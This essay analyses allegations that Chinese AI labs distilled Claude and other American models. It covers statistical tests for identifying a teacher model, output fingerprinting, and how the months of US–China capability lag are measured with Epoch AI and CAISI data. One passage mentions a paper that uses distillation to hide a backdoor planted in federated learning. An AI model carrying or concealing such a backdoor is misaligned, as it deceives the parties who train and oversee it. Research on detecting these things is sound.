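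Alibaba and MiniMax allegedly wanted Claude mainly for coding and long tasks, and such data may leave no trace in a short story. *The Shape of Ownership* (2026) supports this explanation. The researchers planted a mark in a teacher model's answers to maths problems, then trained student models on 1,000 of the teacher's answers, a mix of maths and general ones. When only 50 of the 1,000 were maths answers, the student reproduced the mark on 57 of 100 maths questions and on none of 100 general ones.

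It therefore makes sense to look for traces in the work the labs wanted help with. *When Agents Look the Same* (2026) compared how models use tools, and found that the reasoning version of Kimi K2 resembled Claude Sonnet 4.5 more than any other non-Anthropic model did. Both tended to verify an email address when the task didn't call for it. A shared habit like this is better evidence of distillation than a shared step that the task requires, though Kimi could have picked it up from public examples of Claude at work. On tasks that both models completed correctly, their tool choices had a similarity score of 0.66, compared with 0.20 for GPT-5 and Claude. On tasks that both failed, the score fell to 0.36, and Kimi was slightly closer to GPT-5 than to Claude.

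### Statistical tests for a teacher

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can calculate the probability it gives to any text, including Claude's. High probability alone proves nothing, because every competent model finds some texts easy to predict. Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, get around this by comparing the suspect with an earlier model from the same family:

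score = ℓ(earlier model) − ℓ(suspect)

Here ℓ is the average next-token loss on a candidate teacher's text, so a high score means the suspect has become much better at predicting that teacher's text. In an invented example, the loss falls from 1.1 to 0.8 on R1's text and from 1.0 to 0.9 on Claude's between two versions of a model. The scores are 0.3 and 0.1, so R1 is the more likely teacher.

Rawat and colleagues tried this on 19 student models they had trained, each with 1.5 to 4 billion parameters. The method picked the right teacher from four candidates for all 19. It also picked R1 from ten candidates for seven publicly released students of R1, the largest of which has 70 billion parameters.

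It is harder to decide whether a model had any of the candidates as a teacher, which is the question in the dispute. A cut-off chosen on the small students was right in only 54 per cent of the tests on the public ones. With a new cut-off based on other students of R1, the researchers detected six of the seven without a false alarm. But when they tested for a teacher left out of the calibration, the method identified the wrong model in 5 of 19 cases. An investigator testing whether a Chinese model learned from Claude would ideally calibrate the method on known students of Claude.

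Hidden reasoning is a further obstacle. When Rawat and colleagues gave the method only R1's final answers, it failed to identify R1 as the teacher of any of the seven. American providers hide their models' reasoning traces, so outsiders testing whether Claude or GPT was the teacher also have only final answers.

The researchers ran their method on DeepSeek-R1 itself as a preliminary exploration. OpenAI's o1 and an early version of Alibaba's QwQ-32B came near the top of the candidates. They also used o1's tendency to write unusual characters, such as special symbols, more often than other models do. R1's measured preference for o1's original characters over plain substitutes was 0.94. The preference was only 0.06 to 0.07 for four students that the researchers had trained on o1's answers, and at most 0.04 for models that they didn't expect to have learned from o1.

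If R1 shows the trait about 13 times as strongly as models known to have been distilled from o1, something besides copying probably contributes. The earlier model used for comparison, DeepSeek-MoE-16B, is far smaller than R1, and any change in DeepSeek's data between the two could affect the result.

There is also reason to be cautious about the other findings. R1 was the best match for the later QwQ-32B, which is plausible because Alibaba could legitimately download R1 and learn from it. But R1 and the early QwQ were also the best matches for GPT-OSS, OpenAI's open-weight models. Rawat and colleagues call that result highly uncertain because they had no suitable earlier model for comparison. One of them works at OpenAI, which also gave money to the research group, but a result implying that OpenAI's models may have learned from Chinese ones hardly suggests bias in OpenAI's favour.

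A different test estimates how often an innocent model would look guilty. Chen and Du (2026), in *Poster*, took Qwen2.5-7B as the teacher and trained 100 copies of Llama-3.2-3B. Half learned from the teacher's reasoning and half from reference answers to the same questions. A suspect gets a score for how closely it follows the teacher on 500 questions, and the chance of an innocent model scoring as high is estimated as

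p = (1 + n) / (M + 1)

where M is the number of independently trained copies and n is how many of them score at least as high as the suspect. With M = 50 and n = 0, p is about 0.02. Single questions barely separated the two groups, but all 500 together separated them perfectly. Paraphrasing the teacher's text before training weakened the signal but didn't hide it.

Applying this test to a flagship would mean fine-tuning dozens of copies of it, which would be very expensive for a model of Kimi K3's size. The investigator would also need to know some of the questions the suspect model was trained on, and how its developer trained it. The test might also wrongly flag a model trained on R1's traces as distilled from Claude, even if its developer had never used Claude, because the undistilled copies used for comparison were trained on reference answers and not on any other model's reasoning.

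Anthropic could remove several of these obstacles because it holds both the logged questions and Claude's full reasoning. A provider can also plant evidence in advance. *Antidistillation Fingerprinting* (Xu, Robey and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to choose a teacher model's words so that they leave a detectable bias in any student trained on them, with little loss of quality. The method worked for maths, dialogue and code, even when the student's design was unknown. If a provider put such marks only in answers to suspicious accounts, a lab could much less convincingly claim that its model had picked them up from web text.

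According to Cheung, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in July 2026 that the government had found watermarks from American models in many Chinese ones. This could be the strongest evidence from the Chinese models themselves, but Cheung's account doesn't identify the models or the marks. Contrary to Cheung's view, the Chinese Academy of Sciences study doesn't corroborate Bessent, because a model that calls itself Claude is not displaying a watermark.

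### Traces and ability

A reliable test would show that a lab used a teacher model, but not how much the lab gained from it. In the experiments by Rawat and colleagues, a student needed only 32 examples before the method could identify its teacher. One student gained 1.4 points on the MATH-500 test from its training and another gained 13.6, and the method identified both teachers correctly. In the extreme case, the early imitators of ChatGPT took on its style while their benchmark scores stayed flat or fell.

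A student model might also improve a great deal without sounding like Claude. If a lab uses Claude to grade answers or write tasks for reinforcement learning, the student trains on text it wrote itself. K3's resemblance to Claude is therefore a poor guide to how much of its coding ability came from Claude, and Qwen's lack of resemblance doesn't show that Alibaba gained little from Claude.

### Papers, patents and job notices

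Chinese developers' own documents give more direct evidence of what they used in training. For the report carried by The Straits Times, Reuters reviewed more than 300 academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job notices and government documents. In April 2025, Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese. They refined and scored the answers, then trained smaller Qwen models on them. In February 2026, researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the food-delivery company Meituan described having GPT-4o write plans for teams of AI agents working on programming problems. They used the plans to train a smaller model to organize such teams.

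The review also found companies developing software to automate this work and specialist workers preparing the training material. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the appeal was being able to reuse the result of one expensive query. This is good evidence that some Chinese developers train on answers from American models. But the published examples mostly involve small models and teacher models well behind the frontier, and a company's research paper doesn't necessarily describe how it builds its flagship model.

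Government documents encourage distillation but contain no instruction for companies to distil American models. In January 2026, eight agencies issued a policy package that supports the technique for industrial uses, where small, cheap models are useful. Chinese developers have recently asked the industry regulator where ordinary use of a foreign model ends and organized collection begins, according to one person familiar with the discussions. This suggests at least some of them find the boundary unclear or worry that they have crossed it.

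Cheung reviewed dozens of papers, paying more attention to military links. Researchers at Xidian University and a counterterrorism laboratory of the People's Armed Police generated eight answers per question with OpenAI's InstructGPT, corrected the weaker ones by hand and used the results as training data. Members of a military unit, possibly part of the Rocket Force, used GPT-3.5 to train small models that summarize computer code. They reported that the small models' summaries did not differ significantly from GPT-3.5's in accuracy, completeness or concision. Both teacher models were old by the time the papers appeared, which Cheung attributes to publication delays of one to two years.

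These two examples support the claim that military-linked researchers train models on American output. The evidence that they also work on hiding it is weaker. Cheung cites a paper from the University of Science and Technology of China as an attempt to avoid detection when distilling. Judging by its title, the paper uses distillation to disguise a backdoor planted in federated learning, in which several parties jointly train one model. Hiding a backdoor from those parties is a different problem from hiding that a model was trained on Claude's output.

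Three of Cheung's footnotes also seem to be mixed up, including the one for a paper on removing watermarks, so readers should check the original papers before relying on those claims. Cheung calls distillation "essential" to the rise of Chinese AI at the start of the article but calls its role "not decisive" at the end. The cited papers fit the second description better, since they describe small models for narrow tasks.

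### The labs' own accounts

DeepSeek attributes any resemblance to accidental contamination, because the web pages it used in pretraining contained answers by OpenAI's models. That would be enough to explain why DeepSeek-V3 once named OpenAI as its creator. It can't explain the millions of exchanges with Claude in July 2026 that Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek in its September report. Those exchanges would have been deliberate, and they took place long after R1.

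Moonshot told Chinese media that K3's improvements came from changes to its architecture, not from distillation, according to VOA, the US government's international broadcaster. A better architecture can help a model learn more from the same data, so the claim could be largely true of K3's ability. But architecture doesn't give a model Claude's dry wit or its spacing around dashes. Those most likely come from K3's training data, which may have improved its ability too. Separating the two effects would require training K3's architecture on the data used for K2.6, and only Moonshot has both.

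## How many months behind, and how that is measured

Estimates of the lag in 2026 run from about six weeks to nine months, and some of the estimates that differ most are for the same model. If distillation saves Chinese labs a few months, that effect is no bigger than the difference between measurement methods. The size of the lag also matters for policy. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues that American companies can slow down by no more than their lead over China. Qian quotes him in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* and reports that nobody in Washington had a clear answer to how large a lead would be enough.

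### Putting many benchmarks on one scale

Benchmark percentages don't convert directly into months. Two models can both score 99 per cent on an easy test and be a year apart. Epoch AI therefore combines results from many benchmarks into one score per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

The method comes from the design of exams, where examiners have to compare students who sat papers of different difficulty. A pseudonymous analyst, scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, explains how it works for AI. Each model has an ability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope a. The expected score is

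score = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(C − D)))

A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50 per cent on it. Epoch AI looks for the ability and difficulty values that together best reproduce all the known scores. It fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150.

In Epoch AI's data from September 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 157.3 points and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 has 162.5. Both would score above 99 per cent on a hypothetical benchmark with a difficulty of 130 and a slope of 0.2. If the difficulty were 160 instead, K3 would score 37 per cent and Fable 62 per cent. The same difference in ability therefore produces a gap of less than one percentage point on the easier benchmark and 25 percentage points on the harder one.

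Epoch AI also finds that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since OpenAI introduced its first reasoning models in September 2024. Models without long reasoning had improved by 6 points a year. At the faster rate, one month of progress equals a little over one point.

### Kimi K3, worked several ways

The simplest conversion divides the difference in score by the frontier's yearly rate:

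lag in months = 12 × (American score − Chinese score) / 14

When Moonshot released K3 on 16 July 2026, Fable 5 was 5.2 points ahead, which the formula converts to a lag of 4.4 months. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, and Epoch AI scored it at 167. K3's lag by this formula rose to 8.3 months, although K3 hadn't changed. The formula treats the leader as if it were always on the trend line, and Astra was almost two points above it.

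The other method measures the time since an American model first reached the Chinese model's score. For K3, that model was GPT-5.4 Pro, which came out on 5 March with 158.6 points. K3 followed 4.4 months later. The two methods agree here by luck, and small changes in the rules make their results differ.

| How to measure K3's lag | American reference point | Months |
|---|---|---|
| Score difference, 16 July | Fable 5, 162.5 | 4.4 |
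| Score difference, 3 September | GPT-6 Astra, 167 | 8.3 |
| First American model at K3's level, 16 July | GPT-5.4 Pro, 5 March | 4.4 |
| First American model at K3's level, 3 September | GPT-5.4 Pro, 5 March | 6.0 |
| The same, leaving out Pro versions, 16 July | GPT-5.5, 23 April | 2.8 |
| Last American record below K3's level, 16 July | GPT-5.3 Codex, 5 February | 5.3 |
| Date when the trend line passed K3's score, 16 July | About 10 February | 5.1 |

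The lag by date grows by a day every day until a better Chinese model appears, so an estimate made on the day a Chinese model is released catches the lag at its smallest. The estimate also depends on whether it counts OpenAI's Pro versions, which use more computing power for each answer. If only ordinary versions are counted, K3 would be less than three months behind.

K3's score is also uncertain, and Epoch AI gives it a 90 per cent interval of 154.7 to 159.7. An American model had passed the bottom of that range by 11 December 2025, but none passed the top until 23 April 2026. Even if all the American scores were exact, K3's lag on release day could be from 2.8 to 7.1 months, so a quoted lag of "4.4 months" is too precise.

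All these figures measure how long ago an American model had K3's ability. Another measure is how long Chinese labs will take to reach today's American level. scaling01 estimated this for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave to selected customers on 7 April 2026 and which scaling01 puts at about 161 points. On the trend for all Chinese labs, they would reach 161 in March 2027, 11 months after Mythos. On its own, steeper trend, Moonshot would reach it about 8.6 months after Mythos. One unexpectedly good model would change these forecasts.

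### Why the published estimates differ

Published estimates use different models, tests and dates. In May, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) estimated that DeepSeek's V4 Pro was about 8 months behind. Two months later, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that model similar overall to GPT-5.2, which was six months older. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports an estimate by the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) for cyber skills alone. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, from late November, reports two more, one by Epoch AI and one by Mozilla, the maker of Firefox.

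| Source | Models and period | Tests | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese models, 2023 to 2025 | ECI | 7 on average, range 4 to 14 |
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight models, from January 2026 | ECI | 4 on average |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | Nine benchmarks, two of them non-public | About 8 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Nine benchmarks, one of them non-public | About 6 |
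| scaling01 | Kimi K3, July 2026 | Artificial Analysis index | 1.2 to 1.6, or 2.9 by trend |
| scaling01 | Kimi K3, July 2026 | ECI, preliminary score | 4.4 to 5.3, or 6.1 by trend |
| UK AISI, in The Decoder | Open-weight models, by mid-2026 | Cyber tasks | 4 to 7 |
| Mozilla, in Tom's Hardware | Open-weight models, September 2026 | Not given | 3 to 6 |
| Epoch AI, in Tom's Hardware | GLM-5.3 against Claude Opus 5.5, autumn 2026 | Not given | 6 to 7 |
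| Tom's Hardware | Chinese models if limits on distillation hold them back | None | Up to 9 |

CAISI and Epoch AI get nearly the same answer from different tests when they look at the same model, so they disagree less than the table suggests. V4 Pro scores 149.2 on the ECI, and GPT-5, the first American model to score higher, came out 8.5 months earlier. CAISI also found V4 most similar to GPT-5. For GLM-5.2, matching dates on the ECI gives a gap of 6.9 months, close to CAISI's six.

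Much of the remaining spread arises because American models improve in jumps. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 came out four days before V4 and scored less than two points higher, but it was 5.0 months behind by date, compared with 8.5 for V4. K2.6 had just passed GPT-5 Pro, so its nearest American equivalent was Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025. V4 had not quite reached GPT-5, from August.

Epoch AI's figures for open-weight models in 2026 are hard to reconcile, and they can be used to make China look either close or far behind. Epoch gives an average lag of 4 months and an average gap of 8 points, but at 14 points a year, 8 points would be nearly 7 months. It also compares the gap to the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which came out 8.5 months apart. The 4-month figure must come from some way of matching dates.

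Estimates for open-weight models also differ slightly from estimates for China. Alibaba offers its strongest models, the Max series, only through an API. In May 2026, its Qwen3.7-Max was 2.5 points ahead of K2.6, so an estimate limited to open models would have overstated China's lag by about two months at the yearly rate. American developers also publish open models, although the best have usually been Chinese.

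Release dates don't show how long a developer has had a model. According to scaling01, Anthropic's staff could use Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before any customer could. Counting internal models would barely change K3's lag by date, since GPT-5.4 Pro reached K3's level in early March. It would matter more for estimates based on the best American score on a given day. Chinese labs also have unreleased models, but scaling01 thinks American labs spend longer on safety testing and that this could add about a month to the true gap.

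The smallest reported gaps are percentages, which readers easily mistake for a measure of time. The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) reports a Bloomberg Intelligence analysis that put the best Chinese model 3 per cent behind in September, down from 9 per cent in May. On LiveBench, a set of questions and puzzles, DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 and the best Anthropic model scored 83.4. When the best scores are this high, a real difference in ability may change them by only a point or two. Only three of the top 15 models on LiveBench were Chinese.

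Stanford University's figure of a 2.7 per cent gap on Arena is a poor guide to how many months separate the models. Arena asks people to choose between two anonymous answers and turns their votes into ratings, and the zero point of such ratings is arbitrary. If the leader has 1,500 points, 2.7 per cent is about 40 points, which means people prefer the leader's answer 56 per cent of the time. People also vote on answers they can judge quickly, and they can mistake a good imitation for an equal, as crowd workers did when they rated early copies of ChatGPT. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3 entered Arena's text ranking above Claude Opus 4.8, and took this as a sign that the race had been reset.

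### Familiar tests and held-out tests

Distillation could make a model look closer to the frontier than it is. A lab that collects millions of a stronger model's answers chooses which questions to ask, and it has an incentive to choose ones similar to those on well-known benchmarks. Its model might then do well on those benchmarks but worse on tasks the questions didn't cover. If so, Chinese models should be further behind on held-out tests, whose questions the evaluator keeps private, than on public benchmarks.

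On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, V4 scored level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. CAISI, which had fixed its list of tests in advance, found V4 level with GPT-5, which was eight months old. CAISI also reproduced DeepSeek's published result on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, so the six-month difference between the two estimates probably comes from the choice of tests rather than false scores.

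PortBench, CAISI's private programming test, tests whether a model can rewrite a command-line tool in another programming language, while the public SWE-bench Verified tests whether it can fix reported bugs in well-known open-source software. The results below combine CAISI's evaluation of V4 with its later evaluation of GLM-5.2.

| Model | SWE-bench Verified (public) | PortBench (private) |
|---|---|---|
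| GPT-5.5 | 81 | 78 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 87 | 61 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 79 | 60 |
| GLM-5.2 | 75 | 42 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 74 | 44 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 73 | 41 |

CAISI points out that GPT-5.5 beat GLM-5.2 by 6 points on the public test and by 36 on the private one. Z.AI had described GLM-5.2's coding ability as between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but on PortBench the model scored well below even Opus 4.6.

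The bottom row weakens the case against the Chinese labs in particular. OpenAI's small GPT-5.4 mini has almost the same two scores as V4 and GLM-5.2, and nobody suspects OpenAI of copying Claude. PortBench may simply be harder, and a hard test separates models that score about the same on an easier one. Similarly, Anthropic's Opus 4.8 scored 8 points higher than Opus 4.6 on the public test but hardly any higher on PortBench. However, GPT-5.4 mini isn't a perfect control, because it is probably distilled from a larger OpenAI model, and distilled models may do worse on unfamiliar work regardless of which company made the teacher model.

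The tests V4 did poorly on aren't all private either. On CTF-Archive, a set of hacking challenges that CAISI describes as public, GPT-5.5 solved 71 per cent, while V4 and GPT-5.4 mini each solved 32 per cent. On ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract puzzles whose questions only a few outside parties may have seen, V4 scored 46, compared with 63 for Opus 4.6 and 79 for GPT-5.5.

Labs everywhere also train for the benchmarks where they trail. In Interconnects' *GLM-5.3*, Lambert writes that many companies buy data for those benchmarks, and he calls a subtle version of this the industry standard. He considers GLM-5.3's published scores genuine but thinks the model is probably narrower than Claude Fable or OpenAI's GPT Sol. A lab can get high scores from a narrower model by distilling, buying training tasks, or running a lot of reinforcement learning on a few kinds of problem.

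K3's results were also uneven. scaling01 counts 35 benchmarks in Moonshot's announcement, and K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of them and Fable 5 on 12. Two-thirds of the 35 tested vision or agentic work, and none tested cyber skills or long documents. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems on which Epoch AI tests models itself, K3 still scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old.

The cyber results were worse. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. On average, K3 reached step 17 and the best American models reached step 28.5. In a second test, based on 41 flaws in the software that runs code inside the Chrome browser, K3 never took full control of the target, while the best American models did so in about 20 cases. K3 still did better than GLM-5.2 in both tests, and it completed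 the whole network attack in one of ten attempts.

K3 trails American models most in cyber, as one might expect given that American providers block many cyber requests and so leave less to copy. GLM-5.2, however, trails less in cyber than it does overall. CAISI found its cyber skills similar to those of Opus 4.6, which was four months older, while its overall ability matched a model six months older. Open-weight models have also been catching up in cyber. The Decoder reports that UK AISI estimated their cyber lag at six to ten months at the start of 2025, compared with the more recent estimate of four to seven.

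The ECI seems to inflate Chinese models' scores only modestly, if at all. If it did inflate them, CAISI's lags for V4 and GLM-5.2, which are based partly on private tests, should be longer than the ECI's, but they are slightly shorter. Private tests are a small part of CAISI's set, though, so this check would miss a moderate bias. Popular leaderboards and the benchmark results that labs publish with their own models are much less reliable.

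Testers also have to know which model they are scoring, since Anthropic alleges that Moonshot and DeepSeek passed some customers' requests to Claude. CAISI ran downloaded copies of V4 and GLM-5.2 on its own servers. Nobody could do that with K3 when the first headlines appeared, because Moonshot did not plan to publish the weights until 27 July.

### A floor under the lag

The delay involved in copying puts a floor under the lag for any skill that a lab gets only by distillation:

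lag ≥ wait for access + collection + training + testing and release

If these steps took one, three, six and two weeks (invented durations), the minimum lag would be 12 weeks when a lab ran them in sequence. A lab can shorten the lag by running some steps in parallel, but it can't reduce it to zero.

The ECI shows how long Chinese labs have taken to match each American record. The table uses scores and release dates from Epoch AI.

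| American model and release | ECI | First Chinese model to match it | Months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, June 2024 | 130.0 | DeepSeek-V3 | 6.2 |
| o1-mini, September 2024 | 136.6 | DeepSeek-R1 | 4.3 |
| o1, December 2024 | 142.7 | Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 7.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, March 2025 | 144.6 | Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 3.8 |
| o3, April 2025 | 147.1 | Kimi K2.5 | 9.4 |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | 150.0 | GLM-5.1 | 8.0 |
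| Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | 153.1 | Qwen3.7-Max | 6.0 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex, February 2026 | 156.2 | Kimi K3 | 5.3 |

No Chinese lab matched an American record in less than 3.8 months. Such a lag would be expected if the labs depended on copying, since each cycle takes months, but also if they had fewer chips and no access to Claude at all. A lag longer than the minimum time copying takes fits both explanations, so the lag can only be evidence against distillation, and only when a Chinese model is better than copying in the available time would allow.

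R1 comes closest to such a case. DeepSeek released it 34 days after the full version of o1, and R1 scored three points above o1-mini, the best model OpenAI had offered before the full o1. DeepSeek could have trained R1 on some of o1's answers in the last weeks before release. But reinforcement learning without worked examples had already made R1-Zero nearly as good at maths as R1, so those three points more likely came from DeepSeek's own training.

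For K3, the floor rules out very little. GPT-5.5 Pro had been available for 12 weeks when K3 came out, and it scored more than four points higher. A lab that can collect answers and train on them within 12 weeks would have had a better model to learn from. If the process takes five months, the best American model available at the start was GPT-5.3 Codex, which scored 156.2, and K3 scored slightly higher.

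Anthropic increased the minimum lag by holding back Mythos Preview. About three and a half months passed between the day its staff got the model and the release of Fable 5, which scaling01 thinks is probably a smaller model distilled from Mythos. A lab that could only use the public version had to wait those months before it could start copying.

### The gap since 2023

If the alleged campaigns drove Chinese progress, the gap should have narrowed when they began or grew. The table below uses the best American and Chinese scores in Epoch AI's September 2026 data.

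| Date | Best American model | Best Chinese model | Gap in ECI points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 September 2023 | GPT-4, 126.2 | Baichuan2-13B, 102.6 | 23.6 |
| 24 September 2023 | GPT-4, 126.2 | Qwen-14B, 112.6 | 13.6 |
| 7 May 2024 | GPT-4 Turbo, 127.6 | DeepSeek-V2, 124.6 | 3.0 |
| 17 December 2024 | o1, 142.7 | Qwen2.5-72B, 129.1 | 13.6 |
| 20 January 2025 | o1, 142.7 | DeepSeek-R1, 139.7 | 3.0 |
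| 25 July 2025 | o3-pro, 147.5 | Qwen3-235B-Thinking, 144.8 | 2.7 |
| 18 November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro, 153.1 | Kimi K2 Thinking, 146.1 | 7.0 |
| 23 April 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro, 161.7 | Kimi K2.6, 151.0 | 10.7 |
| 16 July 2026 | Claude Fable 5, 162.5 | Kimi K3, 157.3 | 5.2 |

Epoch AI's scores change slightly between editions. Its earlier data put the November 2025 gap between the same two models at about 9 points. CAISI (2025) tested K2 Thinking that month and also judged it the best Chinese model so far but still behind the leading American ones. The fall from 24 points to 14 within September 2023 reflects which early Chinese models Epoch AI has scored, so it is weak evidence of a real change in the gap.

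A gap in points also doesn't convert to a fixed number of months. The gap was 3.0 points in both May 2024 and January 2025. In May, DeepSeek-V2 reached its level almost 14 months after an American model had, because GPT-4 had remained nearly unbeaten for a year, but in January R1 was only five weeks behind o1 by the same measure.

The gap narrowed most from late 2023 to May 2024, before the campaigns that the NSA, CISA and FBI date from late 2024. Chinese developers could already train on ChatGPT's answers in that earlier period, and probably did. But the American frontier rose by less than two points over the same months, so any competent follower would have gained on it.

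The second narrowing, between December 2024 and January 2025, fits the accusation better, because OpenAI says that DeepSeek had been collecting outputs from its models. But it also fits DeepSeek's discovery that reinforcement learning works on a large model without a teacher, and the curve can't be used to distinguish between the two explanations.

From July 2025 to April 2026, the gap grew from 2.7 points to 10.7. At least part of the distillation campaigns that Anthropic exposed in February took place during those months. Distillation evidently didn't stop Chinese labs from falling further behind, though the gap might have grown more without it.

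The accusers' best evidence comes from the spring and summer of 2026. Anthropic's largest counts, for Alibaba, Moonshot and DeepSeek, fall between late April and July. Over roughly the same period, Alibaba's best score rose by 7.1 points in four months, Moonshot's by 6.3 in three, and DeepSeek's by 5.9 in less than four. At the frontier's usual rate, they would each have gained between 3 and 5 points. American companies that were also trying to catch up improved more slowly. Meta gained 2.6 points between April and August, and xAI gained 4.1 in six months.

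Other labs don't fit the pattern. Z.AI made its biggest jump, from 146.2 points to 150.9, between February and April, before the campaign that Anthropic attributes to it. MiniMax, which had the largest of the campaigns exposed in February, gained only one point between M2.5 that month and M3 in June. Perhaps the campaign's 13 million exchanges didn't teach its models much, or perhaps MiniMax stalled because Anthropic had found its accounts; the two scores are consistent with either explanation.

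Moonshot's K3 also has nearly twice as many parameters as DeepSeek's V4, and a larger model usually scores higher whatever its training data. Nearly half of the narrowing between April and July happened because American companies released little that was better. Their best score rose by 0.8 points in those 12 weeks. At the usual rate it would have risen by 3.2, and the gap on K3's release day would have been 7.6 points instead of 5.2. scaling01 suspects that OpenAI and Anthropic were holding back stronger models because of legal uncertainty. Astra's release in September widened the gap with K3 to almost 10 points.

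scaling01 tried to use the speed of progress to work out when large-scale distillation began. On the Artificial Analysis index, Chinese labs started to improve faster than American ones between August and October 2025, despite having less computing power and weaker models to help them. That is an odd result if they were merely following the same path a few months later. But the agencies date the campaigns from almost a year earlier, and scaling01 doesn't think much of the estimate either. Followers know which ideas have worked, and can train directly for the tests on a public index. And anyone who picks out the two fastest Chinese labs, as scaling01 did, will find that they were fast.

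Differences between skills might reveal more than differences between dates. Anthropic says Moonshot wanted Claude's answers on coding, tool use, computer use and vision. K3 came closest to the American models, or beat them, on coding, agentic work and vision, and did much worse on research mathematics and cyber attacks. Distillation from Claude should have helped most with the skills where K3 was strong, but Moonshot's customers also pay for those skills, so the company would have worked on them anyway.

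## What informed observers conclude, and the argument about chips

Benchmark scores can't separate the effect of distillation from that of everything else Chinese labs do, so how much distillation contributes is partly a matter of judgment. Anthropic and the US agencies know a good deal about what the labs collected, people who train models know how training on such data usually helps a model, and a few visitors have talked to researchers inside the Chinese labs. None of these observers has published a direct test of distillation's effect on a flagship model, and nearly all have some stake in the answer.

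### The case for a central role

The NSA, CISA and FBI say distillation is at the core of Chinese AI development, and they may know things they haven't published. They also had a policy to support. According to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026), their advisory refers to two White House memoranda, one specifically about distillation, and seems to be part of a wider push by the administration.

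Anthropic put it more mildly in February, writing that the labs' advances depend "in significant part" on capabilities extracted from American models. The company gave no figure, so the phrase could mean a fifth of the progress or four-fifths.

A better argument that distillation plays a large role compares Chinese labs with American makers of open models. Sequoia Capital's *To Distill, or Not to Distill?* describes distillation as a cheap way to bring a strong pretrained model close to the frontier. On this view, it may account for a small part of what a Chinese model can do but a larger part of its advantage over American open models, because OpenAI and Anthropic forbid American rivals, too, from training on their outputs. Chinese open models are ahead, which fits the argument. But Sequoia also credits the Chinese labs with excellent researchers and substantial computing power, and Elon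 Musk's xAI, which admits to training on OpenAI's output, still trails the leaders. Sequoia, a venture capital firm, wants American labs to sell training rights to other Western companies, which would help the kind of start-up it invests in.

In *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models*, Wildeford and Bearman make a security argument that doesn't depend on a precise figure. The Chinese and Russian militaries already use Chinese models, so anything that improves those models helps those militaries. Better coding agents also speed up AI research, so a small gain now could grow with each generation of models. Since the labs risk almost nothing by collecting American models' outputs, Wildeford and Bearman want Washington to restrict exports to the labs and sanction both the labs and their resellers.

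They concede, however, that how much capability labs gain from distillation is "unclear and disputed". One reader fairly complained in the comments that they describe an existential threat to the industry and then briefly admit that nobody knows its true effect. A government can reasonably act against a threat of uncertain size, but its reasons for acting aren't evidence that the effect is large. Any other head start, such as a better algorithm or more chips, would compound in the same way.

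### The case for a smaller role

Helen Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, thought distillation was unlikely to be the only or even the main reason Chinese labs could follow so closely. Toner leads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and sat on OpenAI's board from 2021 to 2023. She was working from public information, but she pointed out that know-how also leaks in other ways, which the accusers tend to neglect. In 2023, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messages and took details of how it develops its technology. In January 2026, a court convicted Linwei Ding of taking confidential files from Google, many of them about its AI chips. In April, hackers took four terabytes of data from Mercor, which supplies training data to American labs.

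Toner doesn't claim that DeepSeek or Moonshot received any of this. But a researcher who takes a training recipe to a new employer leaves no trace in Anthropic's logs. Attributing all of China's otherwise unexplained progress to distillation therefore overstates its effect.

Nathan Lambert, writing in Interconnects in February, called the benefits of distillation "very jagged". A lab may gain a lot from a frontier model's answers on a skill for which it has no training pipeline, and much less on other skills. He therefore doubted that anyone could easily express the effect in months, and he didn't consider distillation crucial to the labs' post-training.

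By the summer, after Moonshot had released Kimi K3, Lambert thought distillation mattered even less. In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, he reasons that reinforcement learning (RL) now contributes more of a model's final performance, so the fine-tuning before it contributes less. He sees the clearest benefit when a lab enters a new field, such as the research-level physics in the CritPt benchmark, where American labs are far ahead. Even there, a frontier model's answers are only the start of a long process of filtering, further fine-tuning and RL. The best teacher is also often a smaller, unexpected model, so access to the newest Claude is less valuable than it sounds. Unlike the agencies, he thinks Claude Fable 5 came out too late to have affected K3.

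Lambert has a stake too, since he builds open models with other models' outputs and fears rules that would stop him. But in Interconnects' *The distillation panic*, he grants that stopping the abuse of APIs is important for keeping America's lead, so he evidently thinks distillation has some effect. Uneven benefits can also add up. If a lab enters a new field every few months and distillation gives it a quick start in each, it saves time repeatedly, even though it doesn't rely on distillation for long in any one field.

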